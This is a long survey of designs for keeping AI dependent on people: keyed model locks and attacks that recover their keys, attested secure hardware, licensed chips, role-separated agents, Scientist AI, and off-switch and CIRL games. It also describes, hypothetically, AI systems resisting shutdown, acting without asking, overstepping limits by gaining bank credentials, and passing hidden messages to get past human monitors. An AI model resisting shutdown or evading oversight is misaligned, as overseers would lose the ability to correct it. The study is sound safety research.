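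The owner derives all the key factors from a master key that it never shares. Each customer gets a personal key and a credential file, which contains the factors in encrypted form. The owner can add a customer by issuing another key and credential, without changing the model. But the factors are the same for every customer, so one customer who extracted and published them would unlock the model for everyone. Song and colleagues leave revocation and limits on time or number of uses to future work.

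In tests on CIFAR-100, six small image networks averaged 71.38% accuracy with the right key, against 71.39% for the original models. Average running time rose 88%, from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Nearly all of that increase came from other disguises, such as renamed operations and dummy connections, and the key itself added only 0.33%.

The researchers then assumed that an attacker had disabled the credential check and was searching for the missing factors by trial and error, with at most 2,000 attempts. How well the search worked depended on the number of factors:

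- With 10 factors, all three runs recovered at least 90% of the original accuracy.
- With 44 factors, no run reached that mark, but average accuracy still came to 52.6%.
- With 352 factors, average accuracy was 1.9%, close to guessing.

The factors don't have to be exact. In the stricter of two layouts, the model stayed above the 90% mark when all the factors were up to 4.8% too low or 3.2% too high. Three runs per setting are too few to show how a larger or better search would do. Even the 352-factor key takes up less than 3 kilobytes, whereas Wang and colleagues withhold a twentieth of the model. A smaller key is easier to deliver and store, but an attacker has less to reconstruct.

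### Keys for language models

Some newer designs apply keys to language models. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) trains a model on examples with and without a key and inserts secret transformations into its internal calculations. The model gives a meaningful answer to queries with the right key and a dummy response to all others.

An owner might want to lock only some of a model's abilities. For example, a company could let anyone use its model for ordinary writing but require a key for its knowledge of dangerous chemistry. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a key that specifies how to rearrange a small subset of the parameters. The model runs in a public configuration with general abilities until the key is applied, when the same weights carry out a different calculation that unlocks the rest. In the demonstrations, the keyed configuration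 learned a new language, followed instructions and recalled invented facts, with no leakage into the public configuration. Earlier "password-locking" methods trained the model to reveal guarded knowledge only when a password appeared in the prompt.

As with the removed capabilities Rosati and colleagues studied, the lack of leakage doesn't show how much retraining it would take to bring out the restricted ability.

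In *Locket* (2025), the provider keeps a record of the features each customer may use and attaches small add-ons that make the model refuse the others. This method doesn't use secret credentials, because customers can share them. But the provider has to control the model while it runs, because the add-ons are trained refusals and a customer with the files could leave them out.

"Lock" can also have another meaning. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) changes a model's structure so that it runs normally but is harder to adapt. The model works without a key, so it isn't a dependent component. The paper still follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which applies to every lock and requires a design to remain secure when the attacker knows how it works. Wang and colleagues give their attacker the full locked file, but they leave for later work attackers who exploit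 knowledge of how the key was chosen.

### Keeping the key inside protected hardware

Either kind of key has to be combined with the rest of the model somewhere. If a customer does this by writing the missing values back into an ordinary computer's memory, they can save the complete model and run it forever without the owner. In that case, the lock protects the file only on its way to the customer.

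The usual response is to keep the key inside a trusted execution environment. The processor stores the missing values in its protected area and does the calculations that use them there, so the customer sees only the results. If the processor moved the values into ordinary memory for the calculations, unlocking the model would still give the customer a standalone copy.

On phones and similar devices, the protected area typically offers about 10 megabytes, according to Wang and colleagues. A 5% key for a model with a billion parameters would need 100 megabytes at two bytes per value. Designers therefore often run a few critical layers inside the protected area and leave the rest outside. Song and colleagues cite research that found this division can fail against an attacker who knows the public model that the protected one was built from. They also cite a later design, TEESlice, that resists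 this attack by dividing the model before training. Large data centres have more room. Google's Private AI Compute, which Wang and colleagues mention, runs models such as Gemini in protected areas on the company's own AI chips.

A key owner also has to know that the protected area is genuine before sending it anything. Remote attestation is a way for hardware to prove what software it is running:

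1. The key owner sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The processor computes a digest of the software in its protected area. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the software does.
3. The processor signs the digest and the random number with a secret that its maker built into the chip.
4. The key owner checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the digest against the approved version.
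5. If both are right, the owner sends the key in an encrypted form that only the protected area can read.

Without attestation, the check has to take place on equipment that the user controls, as KeyObf's credential check does.

Attestation identifies the program but does not establish the user's purpose, so a fraudster running the approved payment planner would pass. The approved program may also contain a mistake that exposes the key. Finally, the arrangement depends on the processor's security, but Wang and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected area from their analysis and leave them to those who secure the hardware.

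If the owner releases the key for one session at a time and the program erases it afterwards, the owner can refuse the next session. But the customer then needs regular contact with the owner, and offline use was one of the reasons for distributing the model.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Regular permission can also apply to the chip instead of the model. Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a valid digital licence. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, and somebody could bring the licence on a physical device.

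*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of work. The chip counts operations or memory transfers, and when it reaches the limit it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new licence. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and its licence covers 10²¹. At full speed the licence lasts a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Someone who stole a warehouse of these chips and could not renew their licences would be able to run them all at full speed for no longer than that.

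The original concern was theft and smuggling. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, built on earlier proposals by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues to design the simplest version he could, which relies on the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. He calls it a best guess at how to implement licensing quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has a larger aim. A central authority would issue the licences, and governments or international bodies could halt large training runs, even on chips already in use, by declining to renew licences, which the paper calls a pause button. An authority with that power could also fail or abuse its position, which is part of the case for components that can work alone.

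Unlike a model lock, a chip licence restricts the chip. The chip depends on the licence, but a model that runs on it may be complete, and whoever holds the model can move it to an older chip that needs no licence. Licensing therefore works best against projects that need thousands of advanced chips, and it cannot restrict a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. Counting a chip's operations also does not show what it was calculating.

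Each of these designs also moves trust from one party to another:

| Design | The holder | The hardware maker | The key issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of parameter values (Wang and colleagues) | An outsider may have the locked file but has little training data and no key | Any hardware that guards the key has to be sound | Stores and delivers keys without leaks |
| Split recovery coefficient (Song and colleagues) | Authorised users may be curious but don't share keys | No special processor needed, but the device must store the user's key safely | Fully trusted, and keeps the master key secret |
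| Trusted execution environment with attestation | May control the machine but can't break into the protected area | Builds the protected area correctly and guards its signing secrets | Sends keys only to approved software |
| Licensed chip | May own the chip but can't alter its counter or firmware | Builds in the licence check and protects it from tampering | Renews licences on time, refuses improper requests and guards its signing key |

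The two model locks require less from the hardware, but a customer who breaks the agreement can defeat them. Protected processors and licensed chips are meant to withstand a hostile owner, but a single flaw in a widely sold chip could affect every model or licence that relies on it.

### Law and deployment in 2026

Hardware-enforced licensing is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as needing research and development, whereas governments could already require companies to register large computing projects. The paper considers export controls the hardware-level measure furthest along in practice. Those controls restrict where chips can be sent, but a smuggled chip still works normally.

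The US Congress has concentrated on finding chips instead of disabling them. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for detecting whether someone has diverted them. A committee voted 42–0 in favour of the bill on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation is a statement signed by a person or company, and it proves far less than a signature from a processor.

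In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Rehman (2026) sets out the deadlines in the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require basic mechanisms. It would have two years to assess stronger ones and two more in which it could require them, so the stronger ones might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the relevant passages.

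Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has acted before the law required it to. It belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland, but at the end of November it announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the software estimates a chip's location from data the chip reports and network delays. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for not complying.

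Tracking a chip's location also can't establish who is using it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A chip rented this way could still be at the location specified in its export licence. The Commerce Department addressed the loophole with an interim rule on 16 November.

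## Dividing the work so that no component is a complete agent

Keys and licensed chips control who can run a model. They don't limit what it does for an authorised user, so a company that has unlocked its planner could still end up making a payment nobody wanted. Role separation addresses this by giving each component only part of the task. The component keeps all its parameters and runs normally, but it lacks the means to do the rest.

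To divide up an agent, a designer needs a list of what a complete one does. Yudkowsky, in *Advanced nonagent*, a short reference article from 2016, gives five steps:

1. It observes the world.
2. It builds a model of the world from what it has observed.
3. It uses the model to forecast the effects of possible actions.
4. It chooses between the actions according to how much it values their effects.
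5. It carries out the choice, observes the result and starts again.

An "advanced nonagent" is a powerful program that performs some of these steps but not all of them. Proposals for building one differ mainly in which steps the program omits.

### Services in place of a single agent

Before language models became widely used, most researchers who worried about advanced AI pictured a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would improve itself and pursue goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the need for such a system. He described Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of AI services that each have a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. When people want a service that doesn't exist yet, other services help develop it, so the collection can become as general as an AGI even though no single service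 needs every ability.

Drexler's main example is engineering design. One component talks to the client and writes an informal description of what the client wants, and another turns it into a technical specification. The core of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and further components screen the results before anyone builds anything. Together the components hold conversations, model the physical world and make plans, which are the abilities that make an AGI worrying. But no component has the task of improving itself or bringing the world into some preferred state.

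Drexler also expects optimisation to keep components on task, because a component that spent computing time on anything else would score worse. This depends on how the developers score components. If they judge a component by what happens in the world after it gives its answer, influencing the world becomes part of its task.

He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services could build an AGI for anyone who asked. He also leaves open how to prevent interacting services from collectively behaving like an agent.

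A single language model can now translate, write code and criticise a plan, so Drexler's later work divides up roles instead of abilities, in what he calls role architectures. Some models propose plans, other models or other copies of the same model evaluate them, people choose one, and further components carry it out in small steps that somebody can review. Each model starts its task without memories of earlier tasks. The system can tolerate occasional serious mistakes by the models, as long as little depends on any one proposal or action.

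Supporters of "safety-first" agent architectures also argue that if components exchange plans and notes as plain text, a person can pause the system, read the text and correct it. The system's memory can sit in an ordinary database, where people can check and delete entries far more easily than they could change what a neural network has learned. Supporters also expect some performance gains, since a database returns its entries unchanged. But the argument for inspection assumes that the text means what it appears to mean. Models that train together might learn to pass information in ordinary-looking sentences without human readers noticing, and any reasoning they don't write down stays inside the network.

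### One batch of payments, four roles

Suppose the company from earlier sections has $50,000 in its account and three invoices to pay. Supplier A wants $30,000 but offers 2% off for payment this week. Supplier B wants $25,000 this week and charges a 5% late fee. Supplier C wants $10,000 within a month and has asked the company to use a new bank account. The company can't afford to pay both A and B.

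The planner reads the invoices and returns three options. Paying A and C would cost $39,400 now and incur a late fee of $1,250. Paying B and C would cost $35,000 now and give up a discount of $600. The third option is to pay B alone and leave C for later. The critic compares the options with past records and flags C's request as resembling a common type of fraud. The chooser, the finance officer, signs the payment to B and phones C. The executor checks the signature, sends the $25,000 and files the bank's receipt, which becomes part of the record for the next batch.

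| Role | Receives | Returns | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (language model) | Invoices, due dates and the account balance | Several payment plans with their costs | Bank credentials, and any say in which plan goes ahead |
| Critic (a second model) | The plans, the invoices and past records | Objections, and an estimate of the risk of each plan | Bank credentials, and the power to change or approve a plan |
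| Chooser (finance officer) | The plans and the criticism | One signed plan, or a refusal | Time to check every invoice personally |
| Executor (ordinary program) | The signed plan | Payments and receipts | Any ability to make or alter a plan |

The planner and the critic are the higher-level components and by far the most capable, but neither can reach the bank. The credentials are safer with the executor because a tester can list everything it can do, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that a general planner might propose. If the planner had the credentials, a bad plan could turn into a payment before anyone saw it. Without them, the planner can only show its plan on a screen, where the officer can discard it.

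This works only if the executor stays simple. If the company also used a language model as the executor, so that the officer could type "pay B, and sort out C when you can", the executor would have to work out what to do about C. The company would then have a second planner, and this one would have the bank credentials.

### Letting a model write the program

The company could ask a model once for a program that makes the plans, instead of asking it for a new plan each time. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes this for critical systems in general. Rivelli points out that surgeons, pilots and nuclear plant operators follow fixed procedures because human performance varies with stress and fatigue. Language models vary too, since they normally pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. Rivelli finds it paradoxical to use strict procedures to make people more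 predictable and then hand control to a machine with the same weakness.

In his scheme, which he calls mediated control, the model is a "meta-programmer" that designs deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. People decide whether and how to use each program, and an ordinary computer runs it. Where full automation isn't practical, the model can write a procedure for people to follow. For the payment system, the model might write a rule that pays any invoice under $5,000 on its due date if it matches an order and the supplier's account hasn't changed in 90 days. All other invoices go to the officer. The model plays no part in the payments that follow, so a strange answer from it later can't affect them.

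A deterministic program can still be wrong. If it contains a mistake, it will repeat that mistake every time, and a model with a hidden goal could put a flaw there deliberately. Rivelli therefore makes rigorous verification a condition of the scheme, and he doesn't present the scheme as a guaranteed solution. He wants models to design highly sophisticated algorithms for important social and economic processes, and the people in the middle, who have to approve these programs, will find them harder to understand than a ten-line payment rule.

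### A predictor with no goals

The planner in the four-role design lacks the means to act, but it might still have goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to remove the goals as well. They divide agency into three "pillars":

- Affordances are the actions available to a system.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others.
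- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to be dangerous in the way the proposal describes, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Limiting intelligence produces a narrow system, such as a self-driving car, which may be safe to operate autonomously on its own task but can't advise anyone on anything else. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the system's actions to stating probabilities. The design restricts both goals and actions because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might turn out to be incomplete.

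Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The weight of each theory follows from

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length)

where length is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. A theory gains weight by explaining the data well and loses half of it for every extra bit. The inference machine then averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

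Take supplier C's new bank account. Suppose the system gives a 70% probability to the theory that C really changed banks and 30% to the theory that a fraudster sent the request. If the company pays, it loses the money with probability 1% under the honest theory and 95% under the fraud theory. The average is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.292

or about 29%. A system that committed itself to the likelier theory would report 1%. If the company blocks any payment with a risk above 5%, only the averaged answer stops this one. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as this kind of guardrail on other AI systems, which would make it the critic in the table.

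The averaged answer should also match the answer the system gives when asked directly how likely the loss is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that if the two differ, the answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. Scientist AI's training penalises such inconsistencies.

The system also has to distinguish what people write from what is true. The request proves that somebody wrote "our bank details have changed", and Scientist AI treats the truth of that sentence as one possible reason they wrote it. Training a model to imitate text does not build in this distinction.

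Several further measures are meant to stop goals from developing unnoticed. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for anything that happens in the world. The system keeps no memory between questions. Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, so that the system can't gain anything by making its own prediction come true. The preference for short theories also works against hidden goals, because a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe one starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would have without it. That penalty helps only if goals take many bits to describe and don't improve the predictions, and Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised theories.

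LawZero, a nonprofit of which Bengio is scientific director, followed this with a mathematical treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It claims that with enough computation the system's estimates approach the correct probabilities for statements whose truth people can observe. For other statements, such as one about who really wrote C's request, it claims only that the system correctly determines whether the probability falls inside a given range. A guardrail needs little more than that, since it only has to determine whether the risk is above 5%.

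LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the central property "consequence invariance", meaning that training gives the system no incentive to influence what happens as a result of its predictions. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and LawZero argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce such a system. This result applies to a training process that meets those conditions, and training a real network on a limited budget only approximates that process. Separate code that people can audit would handle any actions, such as searching the web.

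### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a policy proposal from the Future of Life Institute, is also based on the idea that danger comes from a combination of properties. It proposes that regulators count how many of three properties an AI system has to a high degree. Strong autonomy means performing many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the system wasn't trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best.

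| Risk tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification of controllability, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
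| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, is in tier 1 because it is neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was new when the proposal came out, is in tier 2. To move from tier 2 to tier 3, a developer would need a mathematical proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Nobody has such a proof for a large neural network, so the rule would push developers to leave out one of the three properties.

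It would therefore reward role separation, provided that regulators look at the whole system. The payment planner is general and expert, which puts it in tier 2. The executor takes real actions but has little or no intelligence. Without the finance officer, the two together might well belong in tier 3, although neither does alone. Likewise, o3 might well belong in tier 3 if somebody connected it to tools and ran it in a loop, which wouldn't require changing any of its parameters.

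### Goals outside the designed loop

Role separation assumes that each component does only its assigned job. Yudkowsky describes several hypothetical ways this could fail. In one, designers restrict an AI to text output and treat what it writes as suggestions. If the AI still chooses the text it expects to have the best consequences, it is a complete agent that acts by writing to people, who are part of its environment.

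He discusses a repair that changes what the planner maximises. Let U be the value of the outcome and π a plan. An ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(π)], the expected value of proposing it. The repaired planner picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(π), humans obey], the expected value if people go along with it. Suppose one plan would save the company $1,000 but looks so odd that the officer has only a 30% chance of accepting it, and another would save $600 and sounds so reassuring that the chance is 90%. If a rejected plan saves nothing, the ordinary agent compares expected savings of $300 and $540 and proposes the reassuring plan. The repaired planner compares $1,000 with $600 and proposes the plan that saves more. Making a plan more persuasive doesn't raise its score, because the officer's likelihood of agreeing is no longer part of the calculation.

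Drexler makes the same argument about AI advisers. But he admits that if suppliers compete for customers, appealing advice may outcompete advice that is good for them. A company that trained its planner on the officer's past approvals would again be rewarding persuasion, whatever formula the designers intended.

Goals might also develop where no designer put them. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, developers train a system simply to repeat whatever earned rewards in the past. After enough training, the most successful behaviour comes from internal calculations that forecast consequences and choose between them. The system then contains an agent's loop inside a component that was supposed to have none. Training a system to imitate people could have the same result, since people plan and an accurate imitation has to reproduce the planning. Gwern wrote in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that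 the danger of planning inside a non-agent had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model, could play the part of an agent after training only to predict text.

The harm a hidden goal could do depends on the design. In the four-role system, a planner with a hidden goal would still have no credentials, and a harmful plan would still have to get past the critic and the officer. Scientist AI's main protection is its lack of goals, so a hidden goal would leave only the restriction to stating probabilities. The system could then do harm only by stating false probabilities, which is why LawZero's argument focuses on honesty.

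The opposite risk is that a nonagent is safe but useless. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that only calculates probabilities and works badly because it cannot choose what to think about next. Bengio and colleagues plan to let their system spend extra time on hard questions by searching for explanations, favoring short ones that reduce its uncertainty about the answer. The system would then be making a kind of choice, but about its thoughts rather than the state of the world. It is an open question whether these two kinds of choice would stay separate in a very capable system.

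### Non-agents that add up to an agent

Somebody can connect the components even if each one stays within its role. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. If the software feeds new observations into the next question, the combination has everything on Yudkowsky's list. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to withhold answers it rates as too risky, but this helps only while the operator keeps that copy in place.

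The connecting software is much easier to build than the model. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was a fairly simple program that turned a model built to answer questions into a basic agent by having it prompt itself in a loop. A capable planner could write such a program itself, so the missing executor is little obstacle to a thief. Inside the company, however, the planner can write code but has nowhere to run it and no way to get the bank credentials.

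A planner might also recommend that it be given the power to act. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, considers a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, possibly the most useful one, so the best plan may involve letting it act. If the company asks its planner for the cheapest way to pay suppliers, an honest answer could well be to give the planner the bank credentials and move the officer to other work. The planner could gain control of payments this way without deceiving anyone, as long as the company agreed.

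The components could also cooperate in ways that nobody designed. Drexler thinks that deceptive collusion between AI systems would need peculiar and fragile conditions, and that developers can disrupt it by using varied systems that check one another. His argument depends on developers keeping those systems independent.

### Competition and the complete agent

Gwern argues that even if role separation works, it will lose out to complete agents, partly for economic reasons. When a process has several steps, speeding up one of them helps less and less as the others come to dominate the total time. A company therefore gains more from dropping the human step as the AI improves. Say the AI components take five minutes over a batch of payments and the officer takes another five. Making the AI infinitely fast would only halve the total. But once the AI needs one minute, removing the officer cuts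 the total from six minutes to one.

The human step may also lose its value. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and their choices still won games. Gwern says that from around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

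Gwern also argues that a tool will be less intelligent than the best agent, as well as slower. An agent can match any tool by choosing only to answer questions, and it can do better where acting helps. Systems learn more efficiently when they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem or which experiment to run next.

The claim that agents can match any tool assumes enough training for the agent to learn when to leave things alone. It is also only about performance, not the harm a capable agent could do. Many of the choices on Gwern's list take place inside the computer. For example, a planner can decide which invoices to study closely without access to the bank. The argument about intelligence is therefore a bigger problem for Scientist AI, whose designers want it to have no goals at all, than for the four-role system, which only restricts what reaches the outside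 world. The economic argument applies to both systems.

In response to this kind of pressure, Drexler argues that people pay for services and have no practical need for a complete agent to provide them. AI can also speed up its own development without one, since research tools can improve other research tools. He accepts that in fast, tactical work such as missile guidance or share trading, competition will favour direct control by AI. But strategic decisions leave time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. A person in a hurry can pick from a short list. People can also approve a strategy in advance that allows fast responses, as governments do with plans for nuclear war.

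The finance officer could use that last method by approving a rule for routine invoices instead of signing each payment. This would remove most of the delay without giving the planner access to the bank. But Drexler's argument is strongest for rare and important decisions made by senior people, who he expects will keep their authority. Paying invoices is frequent and fairly dull, so a company would happily hand it over. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

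So far the market has behaved more as Gwern expected. AI companies are building agents because agents make business sense and users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book that warns against advanced AI. Agent products in 2026 usually use one general model for nearly all the roles. It makes the plan, calls the tools, reads the results and decides whether the job is done, although many products let users require approval for certain actions. Some products start extra agents to share or review the work, but these are often copies of the same model with different instructions.

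Using one model doesn't rule out role separation, and in his later proposals Drexler expects a single model to fill many of the roles. The company could run its planner and its critic on the same model and give neither one the bank credentials, and the restriction on payments would still hold. But the criticism would be less useful, because a forged invoice that fooled the planner would have a good chance of fooling the critic too.

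## Designing AI that needs people in order to act

In the four-role payment system, the finance officer can stop a payment because the planner has no bank credentials. If somebody gave the planner those credentials, nothing in its design would make it keep asking the officer. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues have tried to give machines a reason to ask. Their machine's objective is to do what a person wants, but its designers don't tell it exactly what that is. The machine then lacks knowledge that the person has, so it does better by letting her decide.

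### An objective that only the person knows

Programmers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and it's easy to choose a bad one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

They propose a game between a human and a robot, known as CIRL after the paper's title or, more broadly, as an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

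R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching what she does.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also works out goals from behaviour, but it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In CIRL, the human can get a better result by teaching the robot. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns that she prefers staples but not that the preference is slight, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own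 turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The researchers also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from the demonstrations of a simulated human, with 500 random sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach left the robot with a better estimate of the preferences than demonstrations that simply earned the most reward.

The robot in the paperclip example needs the human only while it is learning. In the deployment phase, it acts alone on its average estimate of her preferences. CIRL therefore makes a machine depend on people for information, but doesn't by itself make it ask permission.

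### The value of asking first

The same four researchers studied permission in a smaller model. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can:

- act immediately and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch, which yields U
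- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Without her help, the robot can do no better than the larger of E[U], the expected value of acting, and 0. If it waits and she decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive. The expected result is E[max(U, 0)], so the gain from deferring to her is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

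This gain is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as either alternative. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Economists know this as the rule that free information never makes a decision worse, and here the information is the human's choice.

Suppose the payment planner does have bank credentials, and a payment is worth +10 if the invoice is genuine and −10 if it isn't. If the probability that the invoice is genuine is 0.6, paying without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking an officer who is always right yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because only genuine invoices are paid. An officer who is wrong 5% of the time blocks some genuine payments and lets through some bad ones, which lowers the average to 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.5.

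| Probability that the invoice is genuine | Pay without asking | Ask an officer who is never wrong | Ask an officer who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The confident planner does better alone than with the fallible officer. If p is the probability that the invoice is genuine (at least 0.5) and e is the officer's error rate, asking changes the expected result by 10 × (1 − p − e). So the planner gains from asking only while its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is higher than the officer's. CIRL is designed to make the planner learn, which reduces its chance of being wrong. The officer's error rate doesn't fall as a result, so the gain from asking shrinks and eventually becomes a loss.

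Higher stakes delay the reversal. If a bad payment cost 60 instead of 10, the confident planner would get 9.3 by acting alone and about 9.4 by asking, even though the officer is fallible. This kind of dependence therefore lasts longest where a mistake would do the most damage, provided the machine estimates the damage correctly.

The reversal comes earlier when the officer's time is counted. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking and overseeing each carry a separate penalty, so a question that doesn't change the decision is a pure loss. At a probability of 0.99, even a perfect officer adds only 0.1, and an interruption with a penalty of 0.2 would outweigh that gain.

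### When a machine should not defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, they point out, shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices track the action's value. The second is the expected loss if she overruled the robot at random. In the toddler example, σ² is small because the car has little uncertainty about where it should go, and π′ is small because the child can't judge the driving.

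Keeping the machine permanently unsure doesn't solve this, because a machine that underestimates its own knowledge asks when it should act. The researchers found that the lost value grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A related paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), concludes that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can always do better than one that simply obeys. But the robot can also be wrong about what people care about, so the paper suggests a middle ground that favors obedience.

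The human may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each player only a partial view. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this work shows that private information can lead even a machine that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. For example, a supplier might warn the planner that deliveries will stop tonight unless the company pays. If the officer hasn't seen the warning and would refuse the payment, the company is better off when the planner pays without asking. The officer couldn't easily tell a planner that does this from one that is malfunctioning.

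### Errors the machine cannot detect

The off-switch game assumes that the machine's probabilities and reward formula are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one wrong sign in the formula can make a machine disregard the human. In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. One machine in ten has a plus sign instead of a minus. It calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends.

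θ is 1 for half of these machines, so 5% of all machines cause a loss of 50. Even if the other 95% do as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine treats the command as evidence about θ, but its formula favours continuing for both values of θ, so it can't make use of what the human knows.

Carey next considers a machine hard-coded to always stop on command. The human can recommend the safe action first and then order a shutdown. A working machine takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action, and the human stops it before it does any damage. The average rises to 0.9.

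The improvement disappears if a faulty machine can avoid the situations in which a person can press the button. Carey tries two remedies. If the designers give the machine a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, so nobody benefits from it. If they give it exactly what it would have earned by continuing, its behaviour depends on trivial incentives. It accepts those situations if avoiding them takes slightly more effort, but avoids them if, say, the button's parts have some other small use.

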